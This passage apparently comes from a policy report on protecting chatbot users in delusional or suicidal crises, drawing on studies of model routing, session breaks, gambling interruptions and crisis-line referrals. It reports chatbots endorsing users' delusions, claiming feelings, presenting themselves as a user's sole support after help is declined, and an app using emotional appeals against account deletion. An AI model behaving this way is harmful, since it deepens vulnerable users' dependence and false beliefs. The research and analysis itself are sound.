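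Testing began later that month. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress.

OpenAI has not published a separate estimate of the effect of routing. The improvement OpenAI reported in October 2025 was for an update to the default model, so it can't be credited to routing.

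Indirect evidence suggests that switching models could help even if the harmful history stays in the context. In the *DelusionEval* replay test, some models endorsed delusions far less often than others when given the same real conversations. The test gives less support to OpenAI's preference for reasoning models, because extra reasoning barely improved GPT-5.4's replies.

OpenAI withdrew the feature for most users on 11 December 2025, when it stopped automatically switching people on the free and Go plans to reasoning models, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes. This also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. An unnamed source said the reasoning models' slowness had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI justified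 losing the safeguard by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. If the default model handles a crisis as well as a reasoning model, routing adds little. But a safety measure that depends on a feature built for another purpose can be lost when that feature is removed for commercial reasons.

### How users reacted

Many users resented the switching. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". A Reddit user paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) objected that new safety updates were blocking conversations they had been having safely for months.

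The complaints became part of a larger campaign to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 57,419 posts from the campaign. About 8% mainly concerned routing and other changes to how the model behaved. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common reason was trust and an ongoing relationship with it (37%). The posts can't show how a typical user felt, because they came from only 6,270 accounts and from people motivated enough to campaign.

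Campaigners often called the newer models cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same 14 scripted emotional conversations. An LLM judge rated GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini almost equally empathetic (8.73 and 8.83 out of 10). GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). When a simulated minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection scored only 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

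A safer model therefore doesn't have to be less empathetic, at least by this measure. But users may have missed things the judge didn't rate, such as familiar jokes or a tone that had developed over months.

### What each method costs the user

| Method | What the user may notice | What may be lost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the context | The chatbot forgets things or changes its mind | Disclosures and shared history | Keeps a false claim or removes a warning sign |
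| Activation capping | A less intimate or theatrical manner | The character the user knows | Earlier bad replies still influence the model, or the limit doesn't suit the language |
| Routing | A new style and perhaps a slower reply | Continuity, and trust if the switch is hidden | Misses the danger, reacts to a harmless message, or picks a model that accepts the same false claims |

An operator could combine these methods by sending the conversation to a safer model and replacing the harmful history with a note, so that hundreds of earlier messages of agreement don't influence the new model's replies. This might work better than either change alone, but it would also make the break in the conversation more obvious to the user.

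### When the chatbot seems to become someone else

A sudden change in a chatbot's personality can itself cause distress. The best-documented case is Replika, a companion app whose maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after an order from Italy's data protection regulator. Replika chatbots that had acted as romantic partners began to answer advances with "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, or from roughly 25% to 38% of all posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and in 40 of them the user described losing their Replika altogether. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those percentages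 refer to the same 12,793 posts, the number rose from about 4 to 63, which is worrying but is weak evidence of how many users became unwell.

Replika's maker changed the app for everyone, indefinitely and without warning. A switch that lasts for one message is a much smaller change, but it may come at a worse time. Someone who has told only the chatbot about a suicide plan might stop confiding in it if it suddenly sounds like a stranger, or feel rejected if it no longer seems to remember what they said.

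Replika's maker let existing users return to the old version the following month, and De Freitas and colleagues proposed that such an option could reduce the sense of loss. That makes sense after an ordinary update, but when a user is in a delusional spiral, the version they want back may be the one that was harming them.

Companies can also make an ordinary update easier for users by giving them time to adjust. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May 2026, paying users could keep using it for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In a harmful conversation the change has to be immediate, so the chatbot has to explain it as it happens. It might write, "I'm going to answer more carefully from here, because I'm worried about your plans for tonight. I still have what you told me about your sister and the nights without sleep."

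## Slowing, interrupting or ending the session

Session friction slows or stops a conversation, whereas changing the chatbot's replies, context or model lets it continue. This friction gives the user time to think and limits how many more harmful replies the chatbot can write, but it can also cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to.

### Five kinds of friction

| Measure | What triggers it | How long it lasts | What the user meets afterwards |
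|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Usually time spent chatting | Until the user dismisses it | The same conversation |
| Delay | Every message, or only those a detector flags | Seconds | The reply |
| Forced break | Time, number of messages or signs of risk | Minutes to hours | The same conversation, unless the operator changes its context |
| Daily limit | Total use that day | Until the next day | A fresh allowance |
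| Closed conversation | Repeated abuse, the user's request or signs of harm | Permanently, for that conversation | Usually a new, empty chat |

A break may change the user's thinking, but it doesn't change the conversation the chatbot reads. In 15 minutes, a user who suspects the neighbours might eat something or ring a sister who doubts the story. Afterwards, the chatbot's context still includes its own messages agreeing with the user. In the statistical model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to users' logs, the influence of a delusional message faded with each turn, and a break adds no turns. The operator could use the break to replace the old messages with a note, so that the chatbot doesn't keep agreeing when the user returns.

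Closing the conversation clears the context, along with any disclosures that the operator hasn't recorded.

A daily limit can run out before a user needs help. A teenager who has used up California's two-hour default by early evening would be unable to use the chatbot during a crisis at eleven that night. An operator could avoid this by still answering messages that show signs of danger once the limit is reached.

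### What ChatGPT and Claude do

On 4 August 2025, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. A pop-up reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither mentions leaving. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) doesn't specify how long a session must last before the message appears. OpenAI later listed these reminders among its measures for sensitive conversations, although a timer can't distinguish a dangerous session from a long homework session.

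Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The models had shown apparent distress when users sought harmful content. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user can then send no more messages in that conversation, but can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

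Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Its announcement includes no data on how reliably Claude recognises such users. The ability to end chats was not meant to protect users from the chatbot, and it does little to limit severity because someone who chats politely through a delusional spiral would never trigger it.

Claude seems to end conversations sparingly. A reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke it into ending a chat, but it kept responding (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noticed that the published instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned ending chats. When Willison asked, the model replied that it could still do so after several redirections and a clear warning, and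 attributed these rules to instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. According to an automated summary of the changes, the new instructions also dropped rules against inviting users to continue the conversation.

Some companies instead make it harder for users to leave. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user who objected that a chatbot app's account-deletion message appealed to "the love that we shared".

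### A study of friction with a different aim

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned chatbot users to breaks, time limits or reminders that they are talking to an AI. The nearest study is *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, August 2026), but its goal was to get people to do more of their own thinking when they write with a chatbot, not to shorten conversations.

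In one study, 24 people wrote short paragraphs using six chatbot designs that added friction, an ordinary chatbot, and no chatbot. One design hid each reply and revealed it for only 15 seconds at a time. Another limited replies to a single sentence, and a third answered only with questions. All six made people feel that the writing was more their own, raising the average rating by 1.0 to 2.25 points from 2.0 out of 5. They also increased workload and frustration, and made the task take longer than writing without a chatbot.

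Friction did not always reduce the number of messages. People sent an average of 6.0 messages to a chatbot that gave one-sentence replies, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot, so an operator that shortened replies to calm a conversation might prolong it. People also found ways around the rules. One participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters when a design required at least 20 words per message.

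Chen and Gero considered making people wait a long time for each reply, but rejected this as disproportionate and possibly punitive. They added that such delays may be appropriate when the aim is to discourage use, which is closer to what an operator would want when a user is in a delusional spiral.

### Reminders and short breaks in gambling

The closest field evidence comes from gambling, where operators have interrupted long sessions and recorded exactly when each player returned.

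Reminders alone stopped very few gamblers. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) describes a study of 800,000 online slot-machine sessions, half of them before the operator introduced a pop-up at the 1,000th consecutive game. The message made players nine times as likely to stop at that point, but fewer than 1% did. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) reports that a redesigned message, which compared players with others and recommended setting limits, more than doubled the number who stopped, though still fewer than 2% did.

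A very short forced break did no better. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling operator, made people on its video lottery terminals stop for 90 seconds after an hour of play. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024) report in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* that a study of 7,190 of these players found no reduction in gambling afterwards. Interrupted players spent more over the next 24 hours. But everyone who reached an hour got the break, so the researchers had to compare them with players who had stopped slightly earlier. Heavier gamblers were probably more likely to reach the hour, which could explain the extra spending.

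### Longer breaks

A randomised experiment on Norsk Tipping's website avoided this problem. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) studied 21,129 players who had at least one forced break during five weeks in 2020. About 60% kept the usual 90-second break after an hour of play. The rest had breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, with a logout button. The table shows how long players stayed away after the break ended, for the groups that received no feedback on their spending.

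| Break | Median further wait | A quarter waited at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes |

Including the break itself, the 15-minute break typically kept people away for about 21 minutes, and the usual break for about two minutes. Hopfgartner and colleagues call the effect of the longest break disproportionate, which is clearer among the players who stayed away longest. At the median, the extra time away after the break ended was 32–43% of the break's length in all three groups with a logout button.

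In a regression, adding the logout button lengthened players' further wait before returning by 24%, and hiding the countdown lengthened it by another 66%. Showing players how much they had bet, won and lost that day had no clear effect on when they returned.

Longer breaks did not change how much people bet once they resumed. The median amount fell by about 20% in every group, probably because an unusually intense hour tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Every group had some break, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

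*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up analysis, suggests why the longer breaks worked. Players who waited out the countdown returned fastest, and those who logged out stayed away longest. More players logged out when the break was longer. But people who were less keen to continue may have been more likely to log out, so logging out may not explain all of the difference.

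The effect mostly disappeared when breaks went back to 90 seconds. Only players who had received more than nine 15-minute breaks still waited noticeably longer, by 60–66%. About 97% of players in every group bet again after the experiment, so longer breaks don't seem to have driven them away.

Auer and Griffiths studied an even longer break at an online casino in Britain. From August 2021, anyone who paid money into their account ten times in a day had to stop for an hour. They compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it for 2,021 players who had reached ten deposits.

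| After the tenth deposit | Before the change | With the one-hour break |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited again the same day | 73% | 32% |
| Bet again the same day | 99.9% | 55% |
| Deposited the next day | 58% | 59% |
| Bet the next day | 66% | 71% |

The same-day effect is large, but some of it may come from the researchers counting betting by calendar day. A break that began at 11.30 pm ended after midnight, so any betting that followed counted towards the next day. This could also help to explain the statistically significant rise in next-day betting. About three weeks later, players who had been through a break were depositing and betting about as much as similar players had before the change.

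### Whether breaks make people want to continue

An interruption might also make people want the activity more. In a laboratory experiment described by Hopfgartner and colleagues, 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Students who then had an eight-minute break reported the most craving, followed by those who had a three-minute break and then those who had none.

The students weren't betting real money, and 15 minutes is a short session. Among Norsk Tipping's customers, longer breaks led to longer absences and did not lead to larger bets, which is hard to reconcile with a strong increase in craving. Harris and Griffiths also describe an experiment with 59 participants in which being forced to stop by a pop-up did not increase craving. Riley and colleagues include a randomised trial in which a week's exclusion from gambling sites reduced craving, though it didn't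 change short-term gambling habits.

Their review calls the evidence on forced breaks mixed and inconclusive, and suggests that longer breaks may work better.

### What carries over to chatbots

Break length has the best support, because the Norwegian experiment varied it at random. The British break was longer and had a larger effect, but it also had a different trigger and a weaker study design, so the difference can't be attributed to length alone. A visible way to leave also seems to help. By these standards ChatGPT's pop-up is weak, because the user can dismiss it immediately and neither button offers to end the session.

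Taking a break from a chatbot may not help as much as taking one from a gambling site. Someone with a delusion about their neighbours can keep thinking about them throughout the break, whereas a gambler can't lose money on a site they aren't using. None of these gambling studies measured debt, distress or suicide, so even for gamblers, a longer absence only suggests that harm may have fallen.

A chatbot user can also open a rival app in seconds, and someone in a delusional spiral may find one that agrees more readily. Hopfgartner and colleagues similarly couldn't rule out that players gambled elsewhere during their breaks.

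Limits that reset may only postpone use. Norsk Tipping caps monthly losses. Forced breaks in its experiment peaked on 1 May, partly because heavy players who had reached their April limit came back. A user who reaches a chatbot's daily limit might also return the next morning.

A chatbot could also reply more slowly. In an online roulette experiment described by Riley and colleagues, 1,002 gamblers played at either normal or reduced speed. The slower group bet less money in total despite playing for longer. Slower replies would help if harm depends on how many replies the user reads, but would help less if it depends on how many hours they spend absorbed in the conversation.

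The gambling evidence supports trying breaks of at least 15 minutes with users who are in a delusional spiral but no immediate danger. The break message should offer a way to log out, and the operator should repair the context before the user returns. The gambling evidence is weaker support for interrupting suicidal users, because they may rely on the chatbot to help them through a crisis, and people rarely rely on a betting site for that.

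### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several American states require companion chatbots to remind users at regular intervals that they are not talking to a human. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may be ineffective and could harm isolated people.

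Their first objection is that most of these users already know they are talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case that this knowledge doesn't prevent attachment and may even encourage it. They argue that people confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding makes people feel closer. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that users attached emotional significance to chatbots they knew were artificial.

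Being reminded that a chatbot isn't human can also be painful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes one user who felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because they had no one else to talk to. Another reminder could deepen the loneliness that led that person to the chatbot.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could encourage suicide by suggesting that the user can reach the chatbot only by leaving this reality. One young person who died by suicide had said in a final message that they wanted to join a chatbot. Interviewed by Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo also mentioned two teenagers who had died and whose notebooks contained a phrase from an online community about "shifting" to other realities. She said it was unclear whether an interest in shifting had led to risky chatbot use or whether other stress had caused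 both. These cases don't show that a reminder has caused a death.

According to Campos-Castillo, lawmakers argue for reminders because they think people will become less dependent on a chatbot if they remember it isn't human. She and Laestadius say the evidence doesn't support this. A better argument for reminders is that chatbots often claim to have feelings, as the chat logs showed. A reminder gives users who believe these claims information they don't already have, and the operator has a duty to correct false statements its own product makes.

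The two arguments mostly concern different people. A lonely user who knows that the companion is software gains little from being reminded, while someone who thinks it has become conscious may need the reminder. Even then, it may fail. One simulated user took Claude's frankness about itself as proof that it was becoming conscious.

The timing of reminders should therefore depend on the conversation. A correction makes most sense soon after the chatbot claims to have feelings, and least sense just after a user admits to having no friends. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also want research on when to pause reminders. A rule that requires a reminder every three hours gives operators little freedom to adjust the timing, although they could still follow the required notice with a kind sentence and a question about how the user is.

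### Ending a suicidal person's only conversation

Losing access to a chatbot can distress users. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) identified emotional attachment in 4,432 posts about Character.AI, roughly a fifth of those it analysed. Some users described intense grief when a chatbot became inaccessible, including one who had relied on the chatbot to cope with loneliness.

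Those users lost a companion for good, or thought they had. A closed chat is a smaller loss if the user can open another immediately, but someone who is suicidal may see it as one more rejection. Ending the chat also takes away the operator's chance to notice that a suicide plan is worsening or to persuade the person to accept help. Even a 15-minute break could leave someone alone when the danger is greatest.

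The case for ending the conversation is strongest when the chatbot has begun to encourage the plan. The person's lack of other company is not a good enough reason to continue. But closing every conversation at the first mention of suicide would also remove good replies, which outnumbered harmful ones by nearly six to one in the chat logs. That ratio alone doesn't justify keeping these conversations open, because a single encouraging reply might do more damage than six good ones can undo.

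When a model's replies become harmful, the operator can stop it from writing but keep the conversation open, using a safer model or prepared messages to reply until a human takes over. Closing the chat is therefore justified only if the operator has no other way to stop the harmful replies.

Anthropic's exception for people at imminent risk follows the same priority, but it depends on Claude recognising them. The hardest cases may be users who are both abusive and suicidal, since anger can be part of a crisis. If someone insults the chatbot for an hour and then mentions a bottle of pills, the chatbot should keep talking, even if the remark may be a bluff. Continuing an abusive conversation by mistake usually does far less harm than ending the only conversation a suicidal person is having.

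## Referring the person to a crisis service

A chatbot can keep a suicidal person talking, but it can't sit with them or arrange treatment. It can refer them to people trained to help, usually at a crisis line, where counsellors talk with people in distress by phone, text or chat. The American crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres that anyone can reach by calling or texting 988.

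### How losses multiply along the chain

A referral has to get through six steps before it does any good. The chatbot shows it, and the user reads it, accepts it and makes contact. The service then has to provide help, and the help has to leave the person safer. Some people drop out at every step. The percentages in this example are invented:

| Step | Share who get through | People left out of 1,000 |
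|---|---|---|
| The chatbot shows the referral | 90% | 900 |
| The user reads it | 80% | 720 |
| The user accepts it | 25% | 180 |
| The user makes contact | 50% | 90 |
| The service provides help | 80% | 72 |
| The person is safer afterwards | 50% | 36 |

Only 36 in every 1,000 people in danger end up safer, although at every step but one, at least half of the people who reach it get through. Showing the referral every time would raise the number from 36 to 40. Doubling the share of users who accept the referral would raise it from 36 to 72, if the newly persuaded users were as likely as the others to follow through.

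Even 36 is too high, because some people would have felt better anyway. If 30% of the 72 people who got help would have been safer by the next morning without it, the service made the difference for only 20%, or about 14 people.

Search advertising is a real example of such a chain. For *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023), Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues advertised the American hotline for 16 days in 2019 to people who searched Google for suicide-related terms. Google showed the advert 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times (4.0%) and made 101 calls from the page it led to, so 0.61% of showings ended in a call. The rate for chatbots could be much higher, since some of those searches probably came from students or worried relatives, and Google may already have displayed the hotline number above the advert.

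A second campaign, in Australia, suggests that people in the most danger are harder to reach. Searches that expressed suicidal thoughts led to a click 3.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for searches about troubles such as debt or loneliness and 6.3% for searches that asked for help.

### What chatbots do when the user refuses

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied the step where a user accepts or declines a referral. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots. The simulated user opened with one of 15 lines adapted from the Columbia scale, ranging from a wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Once the chatbot replied without a referral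 or the user had declined ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

The main measure was persistence, the number of times a user could refuse outside help before the chatbot stopped recommending it. Any mention of a person or service outside the conversation counted as a referral, even a passing reminder that 988 exists.

The chatbots referred the user to a crisis service in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly always named a specific one. They differed much more in how long they persisted when the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept referring the user through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped referring the user after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

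The table shows eight of the chatbots. The first and last columns of figures are percentages of conversations, and the middle two are percentages of replies to refusals.

| Chatbot | Still referring after 10 refusals | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to getting help | Referred again after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 11.0 | 0.1 | 82.0 |
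| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety but almost never repeated the referral. This overstates the difference between them, because Gemini usually had to respond to ten refusals in a conversation and Claude to only one.

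Persistence also measures only an unbroken run, so a chatbot that lets one refusal pass and brings up the crisis line again two messages later scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had a low score but returned to the referral in 76% of conversations once the subject had changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned to it in 1.3%, so it usually dropped the matter for good.

Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked why the user was refusing it. Some of the scripted refusals already gave a reason, such as "No one has or will understand me", so a chatbot could sometimes have responded to the reason without asking for it.

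Chatbots that stopped referring users to crisis services sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers and the user declined. Claude answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and also asked about the user's safety. The reply is kind, but it accepts the role of sole confidant and makes the sort of promise that hospital staff learn to avoid.

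How long the chatbots persisted with a referral depended less on the seriousness of the disclosure than on which chatbot was used. On average, they kept making the referral through 3.0 refusals after a wish to be dead and 4.3 after a stated intention to die. The difference was clearer after the change of subject, when they returned to the referral in 40% of conversations involving a wish to be dead and 68% of those involving a stated intention to die.

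In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version persisted less. The drop was tiny for the two Claude models, which started near zero, and small for Gemini Flash, but average persistence fell by about half in both OpenAI lines. The data can't show why, but developers may have been trying to stop their models from inserting crisis numbers where they don't belong.

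Unlike the script, real users explain themselves, waver and change their minds, and their age and history might affect the reply. Nepal and colleagues also accessed the models through programming interfaces, without the instructions and safety features that a consumer app may add. The audit was in English, and a single human rater checked the coding of a sample of 100 replies.

### How persistent a chatbot should be

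Nobody has tested how persistent a chatbot should be in suggesting a crisis service if more people are to get help. One refusal is a poor reason to stop, because people with severe symptoms are often the least willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. But repeating the same crisis line number ten times isn't obviously better than stopping. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line after the chatbot referred them, and some found the referral distressing.

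Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which prepares ordinary people such as teachers to help someone who is suicidal. One such programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, teaches them to raise the subject of suicide openly, persuade the person to accept help and put them in touch with someone who can provide it. Persuasion includes finding out what is stopping the person from getting help. For example, someone who can't phone because their parents are in the next room needs a text service, and repeating the phone number won't help them.

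A reasonable default would be to ask once what puts the user off the referral, answer that, and offer a different kind of help if there is one. The chatbot would keep checking on the user's safety and bring up the referral again if they mentioned a plan or seemed calmer. No chatbot in the audit combined persistence, attention to safety, clarity about its own limits, and questions about barriers.

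### Trials of answering the user's reason

A barrier reduction intervention is a short automated exchange that asks why a person will not contact a helpline and answers that reason. Studies of three versions got very different results:

| | Koko | Dutch helpline | ResourceBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,580 app users whose posts suggested a crisis | 1,222 website visitors with severe suicidal thoughts who weren't already very likely to make contact | 36 paid study participants with recent suicidal thoughts |
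| Comparison group | Saw a list of services | Answered the same question about barriers, then read general advice | None |
| Outcome | Said they had used a crisis service, usually about 11 hours later | Clicked a link to the helpline straight afterwards | Said they had used a crisis service, an hour later |
| Result | 48.9% against 39.8% | 33.1% against 35.7% | None |

Koko was an app on which users helped one another reframe stressful situations. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a 2017 trial that randomly assigned new Koko users to two versions of the app. When software or moderators judged that a post showed a crisis, both groups saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked the treatment group how likely they were to use one. Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common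 worries about using a crisis service, each with a short reply.

Only 41.3% of users answered the follow-up question. Among them, the intervention raised the use of crisis services by 9 percentage points, a relative increase of 23%. That is one extra person using a service for every 11 offered the intervention. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the rates would be 20.5% with the intervention and 16.1% without it, or one extra person for every 23 offered it.

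These are also users' own reports. Among people who had told the app they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. They may have been hiding a real crisis, as Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect, or some may have counted looking at a service as using it. One of the three researchers was a co-founder of Koko.

The Dutch trial measured behaviour directly. The national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, offers an anonymous self-test on its website. About 70% of the people who take it score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) asked the treatment and control groups why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough.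 Each person in the treatment group then read a message about the reason they had picked, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help.

Among the 772 people who finished the trial, the tailored message did not increase clicks on the link (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). In the protocol for *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) planned the trial to detect a rise from 39% to 49%, based on Koko. That rise is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.5, well outside the interval, so the trial is fairly strong evidence against an immediate effect of that size. However, 36.8% of the people assigned to a group dropped out before the end.

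People who read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55 in the other group). The helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they contacted it. Nepal and colleagues point out that efforts to promote help-seeking have tended to improve people's attitudes but have not, on average, changed what they do.

ResourceBot had the most discouraging result. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) followed 74 adults for two weeks, surveying them briefly six times a day. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, the tool offered crisis services and answered objections. It did so 221 times, and people responded 192 times. In the 165 follow-up surveys they completed, nobody reported using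 a crisis service. The most common reasons they gave were that it wouldn't help (46%) and that they had handled things alone (42%).

The test was small, however. Even if each of the 35 people who responded to the tool had an 8% chance of using a crisis service, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of them did.

### Why the results differ

Koko and ResourceBot served different people. Koko's users had an average age of 18 in a separate survey, and some may never have seen a list of crisis services before. A third of ResourceBot's participants had already phoned a crisis line, and they rated its helpfulness at only 1.1 out of 5, so their objections may have come from experience, which correcting misconceptions can't do much to change.

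Timing also mattered. Koko's exchange began after someone chose to post during an apparent crisis, whereas a fairly low rating in a routine survey could trigger ResourceBot. Most of ResourceBot's users saw the same messages several times and may have begun to ignore them. It also checked after an hour whether they had made contact, which was too soon to count anyone who did so later that evening.

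The comparison groups may explain the gap between Koko and the Dutch trial. Only Koko's treatment group was asked whether they would use the services, while both groups in the Dutch trial were asked about their barriers. If being asked prompts people to reconsider, it would have raised the rates in both Dutch groups equally, and the comparison between them would not show the effect. In the Dutch comparison group, 35.7% clicked the link, far more than the usual share who visit the contact page. However, trial volunteers may be unusually willing, and the trial gave them a direct link.

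Asking the question may therefore matter more for a chatbot than having a polished answer to each objection. A chatbot can also respond to the person's own words, which the fixed menus in these trials could not do, but no one has tested whether this would persuade more people.

### The fear of police

Among Koko's reluctant users, 42.5% said they didn't want anyone to call the police, the most common answer after just wanting to chat (53.1%). The app replied that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* mentions a more recent survey in which many people worried about being forced into hospital. It also mentions a 2024 white paper that found involuntary rescues were rare.

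Counsellors rarely send help, but they sometimes do, so a chatbot shouldn't promise that nobody will come. It might write: "Most calls are just a conversation. A counsellor may send help if they think you're about to die and the two of you can't agree on another way to keep you safe. You can ask them how that works before you tell them anything else." This gives the user some control, and the answer remains true even if a counsellor later sends help.

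Not everyone worries about the police. In ResourceBot, police were the stated objection in only 5 of 82 responses from people who weren't very likely to use the services, compared with 37 in which people thought the services wouldn't help. Reassuring everyone about the police could create the worry in people who hadn't thought of it.

### Whether crisis lines help the people who reach them

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies, 16 of them on phone or text support. Phone and text services staffed by counsellors consistently reduced distress or suicidal feelings during the contact. In a survey of 13,130 people who used the American lifeline's chat service, two thirds of the suicidal users found it helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end. A Dutch study found that chat worked about as well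 as phone calls.

Most of these studies compared the same people before and after contact, without a comparison group that received no help. People tend to make contact when they feel worst, so many would probably have felt somewhat better an hour later without help. The results often leave out people who hang up early or skip the final survey. There is little long-term evidence, and Zuromski and colleagues consider it insufficient to show that text services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour among young people.

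Crisis lines often refer callers on to other services. In one American study, fewer than half (44%) of the suicidal or distressed callers whom the lifeline referred to mental health care went on to use it. That is still far higher than the advert's 0.61%, perhaps because these callers had already chosen to talk to someone.

A forum is a riskier place to send someone. In a survey of 106 users of a moderated Dutch forum for suicidal people, 35% felt better after using it and 12% felt worse. About the same proportion had visited to look for suicide methods.

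### Suicide deaths since the launch of 988

The best evidence on deaths comes from a research letter that Vishal Patel and colleagues published in *JAMA* in April 2026. The United States had replaced its ten-digit hotline number with 988 in July 2022, with $1.5 billion to expand crisis centres (Harvard Gazette, *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives*, 2026). The researchers used a statistical model to project the pattern of suicide deaths from January 1999 until the launch forward, and compared the projection with the actual deaths after the launch.

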